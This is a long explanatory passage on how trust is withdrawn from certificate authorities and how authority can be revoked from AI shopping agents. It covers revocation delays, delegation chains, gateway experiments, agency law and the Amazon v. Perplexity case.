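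Removing DigiNotar from the list wasn't quite enough, so Mozilla also had to add it to a blocklist. Mozilla (2011) warned in a security advisory that if another CA had also signed DigiNotar's own certificate, browsers could still accept the certificates issued under it.

The removal was hard on DigiNotar's Dutch customers. DigiNotar had issued 57,956 certificates in the Netherlands, according to CIO. The vehicle registration agency couldn't switch its automated connections until the police, insurers and every other connected business switched too. Microsoft delayed its full block in the Netherlands by a week at the government's request (Forstrom, 2011, *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise*). Mozilla had at first exempted the government's certificates, but withdrew the exemption after the government audited DigiNotar and no longer considered the certificates safe.

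A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on September 20. Most of its remaining public certificates weren't revoked until November 1.

### A public log of certificates

Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers developed after the attack, makes such certificates much harder to hide. A CA sends each certificate to logs that anyone can search. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which the browser receives with the certificate. Chrome and some other browsers refuse certificates without these timestamps. The owner of shop.example can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

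The log doesn't stop a CA from issuing a bad certificate, but it shows when the certificate became public. This is useful because a CA can write a false date on the certificate itself. *No Root Store Left Behind* (Larisch, Aqeel and colleagues, 2023) describes how the CA WoSign backdated 62 certificates to get around a ban on SHA-1, an outdated algorithm.

### Symantec: removal in phases

Symantec was far larger than DigiNotar. As of January 2015, it had issued over 30% of all valid certificates. Two years later, someone on a Mozilla forum questioned some of its certificates. Google's investigation started with 127 of them and grew to cover at least 30,000. Symantec had let at least four outside organisations issue certificates without proper oversight.

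Google first proposed gradually reducing the maximum lifetime of the Symantec certificates it would accept. After months of public debate, it settled on a simpler plan in July 2017. *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017) reproduces that plan. Starting in April 2018, Chrome would reject certificates issued before June 1, 2016, and starting in October 2018, it would reject all others from Symantec's old systems. The older certificates went first because Symantec had been required to log all its certificates only since June 2016. Google also avoided setting a deadline at the end of the year, when many companies freeze changes to their websites.

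Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert in a $950 million deal, according to PortSwigger's *Product-wide ban on Symantec certificates halted after major websites fail to act*. DigiCert offered customers free replacements, but many were slow to accept them. In October 2018, well over 1% of the top million websites still used certificates that Firefox was about to reject, so Mozilla postponed the last phase of its distrust of Symantec certificates (*Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust*, 2018). Chrome went ahead, starting with a small percentage of users and reaching everyone over several weeks.

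Phased removal also caused trouble for software that copies Mozilla's list. Debian, a version of Linux, could only include a CA or leave it out. It removed Symantec completely, then had to restore it after users complained. Larisch and colleagues propose attaching a small program to each CA's entry that sets conditions such as "accept only certificates issued before this date", so that copies of the list can follow the same policy.

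### Entrust: no new certificates

In June 2024, Google announced in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. Google based the decision on six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, not on a break-in or a wave of fraudulent certificates. Wilkinson (2024) replied for Entrust in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* that the company was disappointed but understood what had led to the decision.

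Chrome rejects Entrust certificates with log timestamps after November 11, 2024. Apple and Mozilla set cut-offs later that month, according to DigiCert's *Google Chrome and Mozilla to Distrust New Issuance of Entrust Certificates*. Existing certificates kept working until they expired, so a customer could switch to another certificate authority at the next renewal. Certificates could last at most 398 days, so the last ones Chrome accepted would have expired by mid-December 2025.

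| | DigiNotar | Symantec | Entrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main problem | Intruder issued fraudulent certificates | Poor oversight of certificate checks | Repeated compliance failures |
| Certificates rejected | All | Older ones first, then the rest | New ones only |
| Time from public disclosure to Chrome's or Microsoft's cut-off | Days, plus a week in the Netherlands | 21 months | 4.5 months |

The speed of removal depended partly on whether browser makers could separate good certificates from bad ones. They couldn't for DigiNotar. Symantec's logs made its newer certificates less risky, and Google had no particular reason to distrust the certificates that Entrust had already issued. The issuer's size also mattered. Symantec's unlogged certificates stayed valid in Chrome for over a year after the investigation began, because rejecting them immediately would have broken too many websites.

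### Two mass revocations

A trustworthy CA may also have to revoke thousands of certificates because of its own mistake. On February 29, 2020, Let's Encrypt found a bug in how it checked the DNS records that specify which CAs may issue certificates for a domain. When a certificate covered several domains whose records needed rechecking, the software could check one domain several times and skip the others.

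The bug affected 3,048,289 certificates, about 2.6% of Let's Encrypt's active ones. Industry rules gave Let's Encrypt five days to revoke them. It revoked about 1.7 million by the deadline, and the owners had already replaced nearly all of those. It left the other 1.3 million in place to avoid breaking websites, and pointed out that its certificates last only 90 days.

In 2024, DigiCert had to revoke 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers because of a missing underscore, according to The Hacker News (2024). Customers could prove they controlled a domain by adding a random code from DigiCert to the domain's DNS records. In one version of this test, the code has to start with an underscore so that it can't match a real domain name. DigiCert (2024) explained that its software had not always added the underscore since a redesign that began in 2019. The chance of a match was negligible,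 but the rules required DigiCert to revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours.

DigiCert notified customers on the evening of July 29. About 20 hours later, its customer Alegeus Technologies obtained a temporary restraining order prohibiting the revocation. The court granted the order even though DigiCert had a contractual right to revoke Alegeus's certificates when industry rules required it.

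Within an hour, DigiCert extended the deadline for every customer to five days. In an incident report on Mozilla's bug tracker (Rowley, 2024, *DigiCert*), the company gave a broader reason than the court order: revoking on time would have disrupted critical infrastructure. Many customers hadn't seen the notice, and some thought it was a phishing email. DigiCert tried to limit the delay to customers with exceptional circumstances, but so many applied that it couldn't review the requests in time.

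| | Let's Encrypt, 2020 | DigiCert, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Affected certificates | 3,048,289 | 83,267 |
| Deadline | 5 days | 24 hours |
| Revoked on time | About 56% | None, by DigiCert's account |
| What happened to the rest | Left until replaced or expired | Revoked within 5 days |

### Too large to cut off on time

DigiCert asked Chrome's security team about a delay. The team replied that it had no authority to grant exceptions to industry rules, but that it would not penalise DigiCert for a delay alone. The deadline was therefore absolute under the rules, but missing it once had no clear penalty. Chrome's team also worried that such delays were becoming routine.

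One critic in the discussion of Rowley's report argued that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates before telling customers, which would have left no time for a lawsuit. That might be right for stolen keys, but doing it over a missing underscore would certainly have caused outages to remove a negligible risk. Still, a CA that is allowed to judge how serious its own mistakes are has an obvious reason to call them minor. It would be better to set deadlines in advance for different kinds of mistake, and give someone other than the CA the power to extend them.

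A large issuer can still be removed, as Symantec was, but it gets more time than a small one would. A browser maker that acts quickly is blamed for the websites that break, while the harm from waiting is uncertain and may fall on people who never learn the cause. Removing a small issuer quickly can also cause serious problems for those who depend on it. DigiNotar hardly mattered to most of the world, but the Dutch government relied on it and asked for more time.

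Preparation can make removal easier. DigiCert promised to support a system that tells a website's software to renew its certificate early, although this doesn't help customers who renew by hand. Ryan Dickson, who works on Chrome's root programme, suggested that CAs could check each domain in several ways. If one check later turned out to be faulty, the others might still justify the certificate, so the CA wouldn't have to revoke it.

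### Replacing an algorithm

A weak algorithm can affect every issuer that uses it. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. But the news site The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies moved up their switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

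Operators and shops should know how they would replace a signing algorithm, even though the announcement doesn't show that any scheme for signing agents' requests is weak. An operator could publish a second key that uses the new algorithm and have its agents start signing with it. Shops would accept both algorithms for a while, then refuse the old one from an announced date.

If attackers can already forge signatures with the old algorithm, they can impersonate an operator even after it switches algorithms, as long as shops still accept its old key. Each operator should therefore withdraw its old key as soon as its agents no longer need it.

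A cut-off date like the one used for Entrust wouldn't work either, because a forger can put any date on a credential. A shop could safely accept old credentials only if it had a reliable record of them from before the algorithm failed. Revocation lists and log timestamps that rely on the same algorithm also need new signatures.

Past replacements have been slow. In autumn 2015, Apple and Mozilla removed their last root certificates with 1024-bit RSA keys, which had become too short to be safe. Microsoft did so in 2017 and Java in 2021.

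### Removing a registry or a large operator

Suppose a registry of agents let an outside partner approve operators without proper checks. The registry also publishes its additions in an independent log. A phased removal might look like this:

| When | What shops do |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | Refuse operators added after today, and cap spending by those the partner approved |
| Day 30 | Refuse the partner's operators unless somebody else has checked them |
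| Day 120 | Refuse every operator that appears only in this registry |

The dates are invented, and shops should move the last date if it falls in the Christmas season. Before each step, shops could record which agents they would refuse under the new rule and warn those agents' operators. If an intruder had stolen the registry's signing key and altered its records, shops would have to skip to the last step, as browsers did with DigiNotar.

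Operators already listed in a second registry would lose nothing, provided that the second registry did its own checks, so large operators should be in at least two. Shops also need software that can handle dates and spending caps. Otherwise they will face the same choice Debian did, between trusting the whole registry and dropping it.

Removing a large operator is harder. A website can replace its certificate and keep its customers, but Muse's users would have to set up a different company's agent. Depending on the problem, shops could start by refusing Muse's large purchases, then all its new purchases, while still letting it cancel orders and request refunds. If an attacker controlled Meta's keys, even those requests would be unsafe, and users would have to contact shops themselves.

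### Who could order a removal

Each browser maker decided for itself to remove DigiNotar, Symantec and Entrust from its own product, without a court order or a vote. A commenter on Mozilla's DigiNotar post objected that Mozilla was acting as judge, jury and executioner, and wanted outside parties to decide. Daniel Veditz replied for Mozilla that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products and that users who disagreed could choose another browser.

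That reply is weaker for agents, because a person whose agent is refused can't choose the shop's CDN. No company has authority over the whole system. Mastercard can stop an operator from using its payment tokens, Cloudflare can drop the operator from its directory, and a shop can refuse it on its own site, but none of them can make the others do the same. A regulator might have that power within one country. The Dutch telecoms regulator, for example, ended DigiNotar's registration as an issuer of legally recognised electronic signatures.

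In an emergency, whoever maintains a list should be able to suspend an entry immediately. Permanent removal should require published evidence, a chance for the operator to reply, and a review by someone who doesn't compete with the operator. Browser makers already do some of this by discussing certificate authorities' incident reports in public.

Courts can also delay a removal, as the DigiCert case shows. A company the size of Meta could probably get lawyers before a judge within a day, but someone running an open-source agent at home almost certainly couldn't.

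## Revoking an AI agent's authority

Most revocations are much narrower in scope than removing an issuer or an operator. Suppose Ana asks her agent to arrange a weekend away. It delegates the flights to one agent and the hotel to another, giving each a credential derived from its own credential. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) uses a similar example, with a coordinator, a flight agent and a hotel agent. If Ana cancels the trip, all three agents have to lose their authority.

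An agent can often pass its authority on, whereas an ordinary website can't use its certificate to issue more certificates. Authority may pass from Ana through the operator to the main agent, then to sub-agents and the tool that makes the booking. Surapani and colleagues point out that these paths can branch and merge, so one agent may get its authority from two others.

Tools tend to cache permissions, keeping a local copy instead of checking with the issuer on every request, so a revocation has to reach every copy. Agents work quickly, so a delay that hardly matters with a human shopper can allow hundreds of unwanted orders.

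### How long each method takes

The bluntest method is to delete the agent's API key, but Aikido Security found that Google keys kept working after they were deleted. Its researchers created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until the key had failed for several minutes. In ten trials over two days, the median delay was about 16 minutes and the longest was 23, according to Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes*.

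Some of Google's servers rejected the key within seconds while others still accepted it, so an attacker could keep sending requests until one succeeded. The owner couldn't see this, because the key had already disappeared from Google's console. Google first closed the report as "won't fix", then reopened it on May 22, 2026 as a top-priority bug.

Ending an agent's login session can be slower to take effect. During a session, the login service gives the agent access tokens, which the agent shows to other services. In Entra ID, Microsoft's login service for organisations, a token normally lasts 60 to 90 minutes. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that a service can check a token's signature, expiry time and permissions without contacting Entra ID. The token therefore keeps working until it expires, even if an administrator has ended the session.

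A service could ask the issuer whether each token is still valid before accepting it. The *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens* proposal describes the extra delay as worthwhile in most cases. The service then has to decide whether to accept or reject the token when the issuer doesn't answer.

The same proposal considers tokens that last five minutes. The issuer revokes one by refusing to renew it. Revocation can take longer in a longer chain of agents. If each agent in a chain of three learns of a revocation only when its own token fails to renew, the last one could keep its authority for almost 15 minutes. Issuers can prevent this by making every derived token expire no later than the token it came from.

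### Sending notices

An issuer can also notify services as soon as it revokes an authorization. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework specifies how one company sends signed security notices to another. A companion specification, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, defines the notices, such as "session revoked". The sender can push each notice to the receiver, or the receiver can regularly check for new ones (polling).

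Microsoft has a similar system for Entra ID called Continuous Access Evaluation. It works almost immediately in many cases, but a notice can take up to 15 minutes to spread, according to Petri's *Understanding and Exploring Continuous Access Evaluation for Azure Active Directory*. The system also covers some software identities. Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) reports that a disabled or high-risk software identity can lose access within minutes to Microsoft Graph, which gives software access to Microsoft 365 data. The software has to support the feature and request it.

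Because notices handle revocation, Microsoft lets tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours, which it says makes applications more stable without affecting security. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) warns that longer lifetimes "aren't necessarily good". If a notice doesn't arrive, an attacker has more than a day to use the token instead of about an hour.

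| Method | Time until it works |
|---|---|
| Delete a Google API key | Median of about 16 minutes, up to 23 |
| End a session, without notices | Up to 60 to 90 minutes in Entra ID |
| End a session, with notices | Seconds to 15 minutes in Entra ID, or up to 28 hours if the notice fails |
| Refuse to renew a five-minute token | Up to 5 minutes, or longer in a chain |
| Withdraw one delegation | As long as the notice takes to reach every service |

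### From the issuer to the last tool

An issuer that sends a revocation notice needs to know when the notice has taken effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages. They study gateways, servers that sit between agents and tools and control which calls go through. A receiver gets notices from the issuer and forwards them to its gateways.

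| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | Nobody else has received it |
| C1 | The issuer's system has queued a signed notice | The notice may not arrive |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice | The receiver may not have saved it |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and saved the notice | The notice may not reach every gateway |
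| C4 | Every gateway has blocked the agent and returned a receipt | A call may still take effect |
| C5 | No forbidden call has taken effect during a set period | A later call, or an unlisted gateway, may still cause harm |

Liu, Yu and Zhang count a revocation as complete only if the issuer has recorded it, every listed gateway has returned a receipt, and separate checks show that no forbidden call took effect. The middle stages, C1 to C3, show progress but don't count towards that judgement.

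They also prove that nobody can confirm completion from the first four stages alone. Two runs can look identical up to C3. In the first, every gateway blocks the agent's calls. In the second, the receiver's message to one gateway is lost, and that gateway lets a call through. An observer who has seen only C0 to C3 has the same evidence in both runs and so must give the same answer. Answering "complete" would be wrong for the second run, and any other answer would fail to confirm the first.

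The proof depends on messages getting lost without anyone noticing. If every gateway failed closed whenever it lost contact with its receiver, the observer could conclude more from C3, but honest agents would also be blocked during an outage.

Existing standards leave much of this unspecified. Under the standard for revoking OAuth tokens, some servers may be notified of a revocation later than others. A newer draft, Global Token Revocation, lets the issuer send a separate message when the revocation is complete, but that message covers only the issuer's own tokens and logins. The draft doesn't require receipts from the gateways.

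### When half the gateways didn't get the message

Liu, Yu and Zhang tested the gap between C3 and C4 on 16 rented Amazon servers. Eight were gateways and two were receivers, each of which handled four gateways. The other six ran the Keycloak login service, its database, two tools, the program that sent the calls, and a controller that created faults. Each of the 225 test calls would either create a file or add a row to a database.

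Each round had three parts. First, the researchers ended a login session and let the notices through. All eight gateways blocked the agent, and none of the 225 calls took effect.

The researchers then ended another session, but used a firewall rule to stop the second receiver from contacting its four gateways. The receiver still acknowledged and saved the notice, so the revocation looked successful from the login service. Its gateways were assigned 112 of the 225 calls (49.78%). They accepted all 112, and every one took effect. When the researchers removed the firewall rule, the missing notices arrived and the gateways refused all 225 calls.

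The researchers ran 30 rounds, then built a second set of 16 servers and ran 30 more, with the same results every time. They counted the new files and database rows directly, so the result didn't depend on the gateways reporting their own behaviour correctly.

The researchers caused the fault themselves and assigned 112 of the 225 calls to the affected gateways in advance, so the 49.78% figure doesn't estimate how often revocation fails. If the second receiver had served two gateways, the share would have been about a quarter. The 60 identical rounds show only that the test is repeatable. The researchers also wrote the gateways and receivers themselves and tested only one login service, whose notice feature was still experimental. The experiment does show that a receiver can correctly report that it has a notice while half of the gateways fail to apply the revocation.

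Receivers can also get revocation notices by polling the sender. In a separate test, one receiver got its notice by push and the other had to poll for it. The second receiver's gateway accepted calls until the receiver polled, then refused all of them. But polling doesn't automatically repair a failed push. Once a receiver acknowledges a pushed notice, the sender treats it as delivered and doesn't offer it again, so a receiver that then loses the notice needs another source, such as a public log of revocations.

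The researchers simulated ten ways of spreading revocations to 1,000 gateways, 20% of which didn't get the normal notices. Pushing notices and letting gateways get missing ones from one another and from a log allowed an average of 0.9 forbidden calls per gateway and used eight messages per gateway. Reading a log every ten seconds allowed about 51 forbidden calls and used six messages. Asking the issuer about every call used 600 messages, and if gateways also refused calls when they got no answer, they lost 20% of legitimate use.

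When 50% of gateways missed the normal notices, the first method allowed 1.7 forbidden calls per gateway but needed 9.5 messages. The researchers counted the method as a failure because they had set a limit of 8.1 messages in advance. Reading the log still used six messages but allowed about 51 forbidden calls. For purchases, stopping about 49 of those calls seems worth three or four extra messages per gateway.

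### The same fault with a live agent

The 225 calls were fixed in advance, but a real agent can change its plans. Liu, Yu and Zhang therefore repeated the test with an agent from MCPMark, a public set of tasks for agents that use tools. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and worked on ten tasks involving files and databases. They ran each task twice with a working revocation and twice with the fault.

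They ended the agent's session just after its first tool call, before the result reached the agent. They waited until both receivers had confirmed the notice, then let the agent continue.

| | Revocation worked | Gateways missed the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Later calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Changes to files or databases | 0 | 145 |

The difference between 31 and 344 calls is partly because an agent often stops when a call is refused but carries on with its task when calls succeed. The number of changes is therefore more informative than the number of calls. In four of the 20 runs with the fault, the agent changed nothing after the revocation, either because it had already stopped or because its later calls made no changes.

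This agent also performed poorly, finishing only 4 of the experiment's 60 runs, 20 of which had no revocation. A more capable agent would probably make more useful changes in the same time and might also do more damage, but an experiment with ten tasks and one model can't show how much more of either.

Companies that accept agents could use the stages as a checklist. The issuer should list the gateways that need to block an agent and collect a receipt from each one. Until the last receipt arrives, a shop could hold expensive orders or check them directly with the issuer. Saving receipts also takes time. In the researchers' simple program, it took 3.8 seconds for 1,024 gateways.

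### Withdrawing one delegation

A notice also has to identify which agents should lose their authority. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes a way to identify them when somebody withdraws a single delegation. Suppose a travel company runs four agents. The flights agent and the hotels agent can each authorise the payments agent, which can authorise the refunds agent. In the diagram, authority passes from left to right.

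```
              Flights
            /         \
    Company             Payments --- Refunds
            \         /
              Hotels
```

The company discovers that the flights agent's delegation to the payments agent was a mistake and withdraws it. The payments agent still has a valid delegation from the hotels agent, so both it and the refunds agent keep their authority. A simpler system would revoke the payments agent and every agent after it, which would stop the hotel bookings too.

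VERA's rule is to list the agents that the company's authority can reach, remove the withdrawn delegation, and list them again. Only agents that have dropped off the list lose their authority. In symbols, where G is the whole graph and e is the withdrawn delegation, they are

reach(G) − reach(G without e)

The rule changes the result when somebody withdraws several delegations at once.

| Withdrawn delegation | Agents that lose authority |
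|---|---|
| Flights to Payments | None |
| Hotels to Payments | None |
| Both | Payments and Refunds |

A system that worked out the effect of each withdrawal separately and combined the results would revoke nobody in the last case. In tests on random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. A system should therefore remove all the withdrawn delegations first and then work out which agents still have authority.

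Authority can also cross company boundaries. Suppose the refunds agent belonged to a bank. If the travel company withdrew both delegations but could revoke only its own agents, the payments agent would lose its authority and the refunds agent would keep it.

Liu, Yu and Jiang tested VERA on workflows built with LangGraph, a popular tool for connecting agents. In 320 cases, an agent lost one delegation but still had another. VERA kept the agent working in all 320, while the simpler method revoked it every time. The researchers chose the workflows, so the results don't show how often agents have more than one source of authority in practice. But they also examined 18 workflow graphs from other people's open-source projects, and 8 contained such an agent.

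The rule assumes that either delegation alone is enough. If company policy required approval from both the flights agent and the hotels agent, withdrawing one should stop the payments agent. The two delegations must also cover the same permission. An agent with authority to pay for hotels shouldn't use it to finish paying for a flight. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) therefore requires a shared agent to either explicitly switch each unfinished task to a delegation that covers it or stop the task.

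VERA produces signed evidence that an outside service can check without contacting a central authority. For a graph of 2,000 agents, the check took just under half a second. But the evidence was about two-thirds the size of the whole graph, so a company might have to reveal much of how its agents work together. VERA also doesn't deliver revocation notices, so a gateway that hasn't received one will keep accepting the revoked agent.

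### Counting the purchases that get through

The harm from a slow revocation depends on how many purchases the agent can make during the delay. Suppose an agent makes 10 purchases a minute, spread evenly across many sites, using tokens that last an hour. If its user revokes its authority at a random moment in a token's life, the token will have an average of 30 minutes left. If the sites receive no notice, the agent will make an average of 300 more purchases before the token expires.

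With five-minute tokens, the average time left is two and a half minutes, so the agent makes 25 more purchases.

Now suppose the user keeps the one-hour tokens, but a notice reaches 95% of the sites after ten seconds and never reaches the other 5%.

- The sites that miss the notice accept 5% of the 300 purchases, or 15.
- The other sites accept purchases for ten seconds, which adds about 1.6.

The total is about 17. Combining the notice with five-minute tokens reduces it to about 3. The table also includes 28-hour tokens, the longest that Microsoft allows in sessions with notices.

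| Token lifetime | Later purchases without notice | Later purchases with notice |
|---|---|---|
| 28 hours | 8,400 | 422 |
| 1 hour | 300 | 17 |
| 5 minutes | 25 | 3 |

A revoked agent can make more purchases with a 28-hour token and a notice that reaches 95% of sites than with a one-hour token and no notice. The notice would have to reach about 96.5% of sites to match the one-hour token. Microsoft's notices may well be more reliable than that, but a company that wants longer tokens should first measure how many sites its notices reach.

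These figures assume that the issuer stops renewing the token as soon as the user revokes it. If the renewal server is slow to receive the revocation, the agent might get one more token just before it arrives. Liu, Yu and Jiang suggest planning for v × (TTL + δ) actions after the revocation, where v is the number of actions per minute, TTL is the token's lifetime and δ is the time the revocation takes to spread. At ten purchases a minute and with a ten-second delay, that is about 602 purchases with one-hour tokens and about 52 with five-minute tokens.

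The figures also assume that the agent keeps spreading its purchases evenly. An attacker would probably move to the sites that still accept the token, as with Google's deleted keys. If those sites could handle all the traffic, the notice would make no difference and the totals would return to 300 and 25. Short lifetimes are therefore more dependable than notices against an attacker, though notices work well for an honest agent that has lost its permission.

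As with short-lived certificates, the drawback is that an outage at the issuer shuts out honest agents, here within five minutes.

### Why the user may still have to pay

Ana may be legally responsible for what her agent buys even after she revokes its authority. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the US rules for people who act on behalf of others, and it distinguishes actual from apparent authority. Actual authority is the permission Ana has given, and it ends once she revokes it and the agent has notice. Apparent authority is what a seller reasonably believes the agent may do because of something Ana has said or done, and it ends only when that belief is no longer reasonable.

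Suppose Ana revokes her agent's authority at noon, and four minutes later it orders a $149 pair of shoes. The shop has not been told of the revocation, and Ana's signed delegation has not expired. The agent no longer had her permission, but the shop could argue that it had good reason to believe the agent did, and that Ana has to pay.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to AI agents and traces it back at least to *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879. A man had led a trader to believe that another person could act for him. When the man lost his sanity, that person's authority ended, but the man was still bound because the trader had no notice.

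Ana has to pay for something she had already forbidden, which may seem unfair. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that the law puts this risk on the person who appoints the agent because that person is responsible for managing what others believe about the agent's authority. If buyers could escape a contract whenever they regretted an agent's decision, sellers couldn't rely on agents.

It is less clear how courts would apply the rule to software. The Restatement defines an agent as a person, so a court would first have to decide whether an AI agent counts as one and, if not, whether the rule should apply anyway. It would then have to decide what a shop can reasonably believe about the agent's authority. A shop that could have checked for a revocation in a fraction of a second, and didn't, has a weaker case than one that had no way to check.

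The experiment with 16 servers raises a related problem. If a shop's receiver saved the notice but its checkout never got it, the shop would have trouble arguing that it had no notice, because the failure was inside its own systems. But in the purchase example, all 17 later purchases are at sites that haven't received the notice yet, so the user might owe money for every one.

Blycha and colleagues point out that ordinary notice is too slow for an agent that deals with many sellers at machine speed. They recommend contracts that require sellers to check an agent's authority and that treat an electronic revocation as notice as soon as it is recorded. This would work between companies that have signed such a contract, but legislation determines whether an entry in a public registry counts as notice to everyone else.

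An expiry date also helps, because a shop can't easily claim to have relied on a delegation that had already expired. An early expiry date therefore limits how long Ana is exposed, even if no notice reaches the shop.

### Orders already placed

Revoking an AI agent's authority at noon doesn't cancel an order it placed at 11:59. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* explains that stopping a request already under way requires somebody to ask the service carrying it out. Information the agent has already sent is harder to deal with, because revocation can't recall it.

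Several signs that an agent has stopped can be misleading. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that reserves something with one company and leaves a message in another company's queue. Its operator cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the program exit, but the queued message can still turn the reservation into a purchase.

| What the operator sees | What may still happen |
|---|---|
| The service accepts a request to cancel | Work that has already started may finish |
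| The agent's program exits | Tasks on other companies' servers may continue |
| The issuer revokes the token | Other tokens derived from it, or orders already accepted, may still work |

In a small test without real outside companies, Zhu and Wang scheduled an action and then tried to stop it. The action still took effect in two runs where they only cancelled the task and in one where they only withdrew the authority at the issuer. It didn't take effect when the service that would carry it out also refused all work under the old authority. A payment company or shop therefore has to check for revocation both when an order arrives and when it completes the order. If a service can't reliably report what is still pending, Zhu and Wang treat the result as unknown, however much time has passed.

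An agent that doesn't know whether a purchase went through can end up buying twice. Suppose Ana allows her agent to buy one pair of shoes, and the connection fails just after it sends the order. If the agent tries again, she may get two pairs. Shops can prevent duplicate orders by checking for an order number that stays the same on every attempt. This works less well with AI agents than with ordinary software, because an agent may respond to the failure by changing the order or trying another shop.

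If Ana revokes the agent's authority at that point, she prevents another attempt but still doesn't know whether the first one worked. Her agent's operator should keep a record of the order and ask the shop whether it went through. Until the shop answers, the operator should assume the agent may have used up her permission to buy one pair, and shouldn't give the same permission to another agent.

Two agents can also exceed a shared limit before anyone revokes their authority. If the main agent lets two others each buy one pair, Ana can end up with two even if both follow their instructions. To prevent this, an agent should have to reserve the purchase in a shared record before it orders. The system must check the limit and make the reservation in a single step, or both agents could reserve the last pair allowed.

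If Ana has only changed her mind, she can let her agent keep permission to cancel orders and request refunds, as a shop might when it removes a large operator in steps. If somebody has hijacked the agent, she has to contact the shops herself, so she needs a list of open orders from the operator.

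## Websites that refuse agents, and what the law lets them do

Ana can give her agent valid authority to shop on Amazon, but Amazon may still not want the agent there. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over this kind of conflict. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, can shop for its users.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Comet is a browser that works much like Google Chrome and runs on the user's own computer. It has an optional agent called the Assistant. The appeals court's opinion, Smith (2026), *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, describes what happens when a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon.

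1. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
2. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
3. The browser requests the next page from Amazon, so Amazon's servers exchange data only with the user's computer.

Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store, and it repeated this after the launch. The Assistant didn't identify itself in the User-Agent header, so Amazon couldn't use the header to block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately changed that header after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

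Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and under a similar California law. The CFAA is mostly a criminal law, but companies can also sue under it. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant off Amazon while the case continued. She had earlier indicated the decision was close. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. She also accepted that Amazon had spent far more than $5,000, partly on staff time to detect and block Comet. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, put her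 order on hold during Perplexity's appeal and cancelled it on August 4.

### Who accessed Amazon's computers

The appeal depended on the meaning of "access", which the US Supreme Court has interpreted as entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity argued that its own computers had never entered Amazon's. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a user's address and card details at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't act autonomously. In its view, Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant, so Perplexity was responsible for what the Assistant did.

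The judges sided with Perplexity. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the judges considered the Assistant a tool. They therefore asked whether Perplexity had used it to access Amazon's computers. They decided that the user had accessed them with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not accessed them by receiving screenshots and returning instructions. The California claim failed for the same reason.

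Neither of the companies' main precedents settled the question. In 2016, the same court held Power Ventures liable for having messages sent through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. But the judges assumed that Power accessed Facebook and mostly discussed whether it had permission. In 2022, a district court found that when a browser extension recorded data that Facebook had already sent to users, it wasn't accessing Facebook. The Assistant does more than that, because it navigates the site.

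The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal law in favour of the accused. They worried that if Perplexity was breaking the law, its users might be guilty of helping it do so.

Smith also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon said the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the court considered this kind of harm too abstract. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

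The decision is narrow. The court left open whether the user's permission would have been enough without Amazon's, whether Perplexity might be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs), and whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself gained access. In footnote 5, the court said that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The decision binds federal trial courts in nine western states, but judges elsewhere can disagree with it.

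Its reasoning also depends on where the browser runs. Muse gives each user a separate virtual machine. If Meta's servers run those machines, Meta's computers contact Amazon's directly, and a court might decide that Meta has access. Where the browser runs seems a poor basis for deciding which agents may shop, because two agents could make identical purchases and only one of their operators would be at risk under hacking law.

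### Back to the district court

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

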